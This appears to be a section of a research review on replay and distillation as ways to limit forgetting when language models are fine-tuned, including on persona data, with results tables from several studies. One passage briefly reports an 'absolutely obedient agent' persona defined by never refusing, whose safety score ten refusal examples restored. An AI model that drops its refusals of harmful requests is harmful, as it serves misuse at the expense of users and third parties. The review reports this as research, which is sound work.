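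*Forgetting in Language Models* reports a small demonstration on non-persona data. A model with 2 million parameters learned to add numbers, reverse them, sort them and add them modulo 1,000, one task after another. Without replay, it lost each earlier task completely. The researchers then used a frozen copy of the model to generate practice problems for the old tasks before each new one, and mixed these into the training data. With this replay, the model forgot nothing, even though the researchers had stored no old examples.

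They also trained a 205-million-parameter model on general web text and then on mathematical text. The model forgot least with KL replay, whether the replay text was real or self-generated, and only slightly more with SFT replay. With LoRA and no replay, it learned less and forgot more than with full fine-tuning.

In the test most relevant to developers, researchers trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, already a finished assistant, to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Llama's pretraining data aren't public, so the researchers gave the model only the marker that opens a text and let it continue. It produced text resembling pretraining data, including the title of a clinical trial, an essay on Cinderella and some Python code.

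KL replay on this text almost eliminated the fall in the model's average score on MMLU, CommonsenseQA and ARC Challenge. Substitute text from the pretraining data of another model, OLMo 3, worked just as well. But with the ordinary SFT loss on the substitute text, the model forgot more than it did without any replay. The researchers suggest that the model then had to learn an unfamiliar collection of texts as well as Verilog.

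Replay can't prevent all forgetting if a model has too little spare capacity. A 6-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens of mostly English text could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English. This limit probably matters less when a model is learning a new tone than when it is learning the facts of an invented world. Only the Verilog test used a model with a billion parameters, and most of the other models had 46 million or fewer.

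*Replay on Demand* (2026) tested a larger model, Qwen3.5-9B, trained on German text. Replaying substitute data reduced forgetting in every group of skills compared with no replay, but it protected knowledge better than reasoning-heavy skills. Developers who replay general text should therefore test mathematics separately.

Zheng and colleagues compared several protections in their biography experiment. Every version in this table scored above 99% on the questions about new people.

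| Protection | Accuracy on old questions |
|---|---|
| None | 11.2% |
| Old questions written by the model | 18.9% |
| Bottom layers frozen | 44.2% |
| Replay of 20% of the old data | 76.9% |
| Replay of 50% of the old data | 80.6% |

Replaying 20% of the old data meant mixing in as many old questions as new ones, because the old data covered five times as many people as the new data.

Self-generated replay did poorly here, unlike in *Forgetting in Language Models*. Zheng and colleagues used only 24,000 generated questions, a fifth as many as in the 20% replay, and found that the model had made up nearly half of them. Rehearsing a false version of a fact doesn't preserve it, though a model can still practise addition on problems it invents.

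### A replay mixture with identity data

*Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) describes adapting NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-parameter model, for use in Britain. The training mix included about 2,000 examples that taught the model its new name, maker and values, and 1,400 answers informed by British customs. Both sets resemble persona data, but most of the mix taught the model Welsh and how to use a computer terminal.

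For replay, Drayson used Nemotron's own answers and written-out reasoning, plus 15,000 examples from its original training data. These made up 22% of the examples in the training mix but about 10% of the tokens. Drayson trained the model for one epoch with rank-16 LoRA.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, with reasoning | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| IFEval, with reasoning | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| IFEval, without reasoning | 79.9% | 81.0% |
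| IFBench (harder instructions), with reasoning | 69.7% | 73.8% |
| Terminal Bench 2 (computer tasks) | 43.6% | 52.7% |
| Welsh version of MMLU | 56.0% | 61.3% |

The model kept its skill in grade-school maths and following instructions. Drayson credits the replay, but the report doesn't include a 120B model trained without it, so the model might have kept these skills anyway.

Trials with a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron do include a version without self-generated replay. Every version in these trials learned the new identity and the British customs. These are the scores with reasoning switched on:

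| Version | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 88.7% | 85.8% |
| Without self-generated replay | 86.1% | 81.7% |
| With self-generated replay | 88.2% | 81.1% |

The recovery on IFEval that Drayson points to, and the fall before it, are both small enough to be chance on a test of 541 prompts. The 4-point loss in maths is about three standard errors, and replay did nothing to reverse it. Drayson also changed other settings between these runs and warns against treating them as a controlled experiment.

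The maths loss may have more to do with how the model reasons than with its arithmetic. With reasoning switched off, a version trained with replay scored 85.0% on GSM8K, slightly above the starting model's 84.1%. If the loss is mainly in reasoning, replaying more worked solutions might help more than replaying general chat.

### An assistant trained on company documents

Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* (2025) describes an attempt to recover behavior lost during fine-tuning, though not on persona data. The company trained Qwen3-8B on its internal documents to make an assistant that could answer questions about them. It then measured the model's knowledge of the documents and its ability to follow instructions.

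To protect the model's chat skills, the company took prompts from the Tülu 3 instruction collection and had the original Qwen3-8B answer them. It mixed these answers into the document training. Answers from the model itself worked better than answers from the larger Qwen3-32B. After this training, the company used on-policy distillation on chat prompts, with the original Qwen3-8B as the teacher. Yiran, in notes on the post, reproduces the scores:

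| Model | Questions about the documents | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 18% | 85% |
| Trained on documents only | 43% | 45% |
| Trained on 70% documents, 30% chat | 36% | 79% |
| The same, then distilled | 41% | 83% |

Training on documents alone lowered the IFEval score by 40 points. Including 30% chat data as replay prevented 34 points of that loss, and distillation recovered another 4. That 4-point gain could be chance, since it is less than two standard errors on a test of this size.

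Thinking Machines didn't publish a score for distilling the model that had fallen to 45%, so it is still unclear whether distillation can repair severe damage. Even with that score, it would be hard to measure how much less training a model needs to relearn a skill than to learn it the first time, because the original model supplied the missing behavior token by token and the prompts resembled the test.

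The model kept its new knowledge during the repair. Its score on the documents rose from 36% to 41%, even though the distillation prompts were unrelated to them.

### Whether the persona survives the repair

A persona may be harder to preserve than new knowledge. Facts about a company rarely conflict with ordinary chat answers, so a model can relearn how to chat without losing the facts. A ship's captain persona does conflict with ordinary answers. Distillation from the original model lowers the probability of "Arr" whenever the captain says it, and replaying the original model's chat answers also trains the captain to speak normally.

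Zheng and colleagues' obedient agent is an extreme case because its persona consisted of never refusing. The ten refusals restored its safety score by removing the behavior that defined the persona. The score doesn't show whether the model still called itself an absolutely obedient agent.

Some kinds of replay data should interfere less with the persona. Developers could rewrite worked maths solutions in the captain's voice while keeping every step, so that the model practises the skill and the persona together. They could also use KL replay on raw text like the Cinderella essay, which contains no assistant answers and so has less direct effect on how the captain talks to users. Plain maths solutions might teach the model to drop the voice only for maths, which many developers would accept. None of these options has been tested on a persona.

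Studies of persona training often measure only the persona. In *OSPD*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used on-policy distillation to make Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct play characters from novels more consistently. The teacher, a slowly updated copy of the same model, saw a character profile of about 2,000 tokens, while the student saw a summary of about 100. Between the 10th and 60th turns of a conversation, the student's consistency score fell by 5 points, compared with 22 points for a model trained with supervised fine-tuning.

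Xu and colleagues say that their method didn't sacrifice general performance, but they cite average scores on role-playing benchmarks, which can't show whether the model got worse at mathematics, coding or general knowledge. Their method also builds a persona rather than repairing a damaged model, although a teacher that sees the character's profile might help preserve the persona during a repair.

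Kuaishou's team came closest to measuring both style and skill, since their final model scored well on character consistency and function calling. Llama-8B's MMLU score fell after Ibrahim and colleagues trained it to be warm. To test whether the lost skills return, a researcher could retrain both the warm model and the original on a few hundred questions from half of the MMLU subjects, then test them on the other half. If the warm model caught up with the original, most of the loss was probably recoverable. Measuring its warmth again would show how the retraining affected its style.
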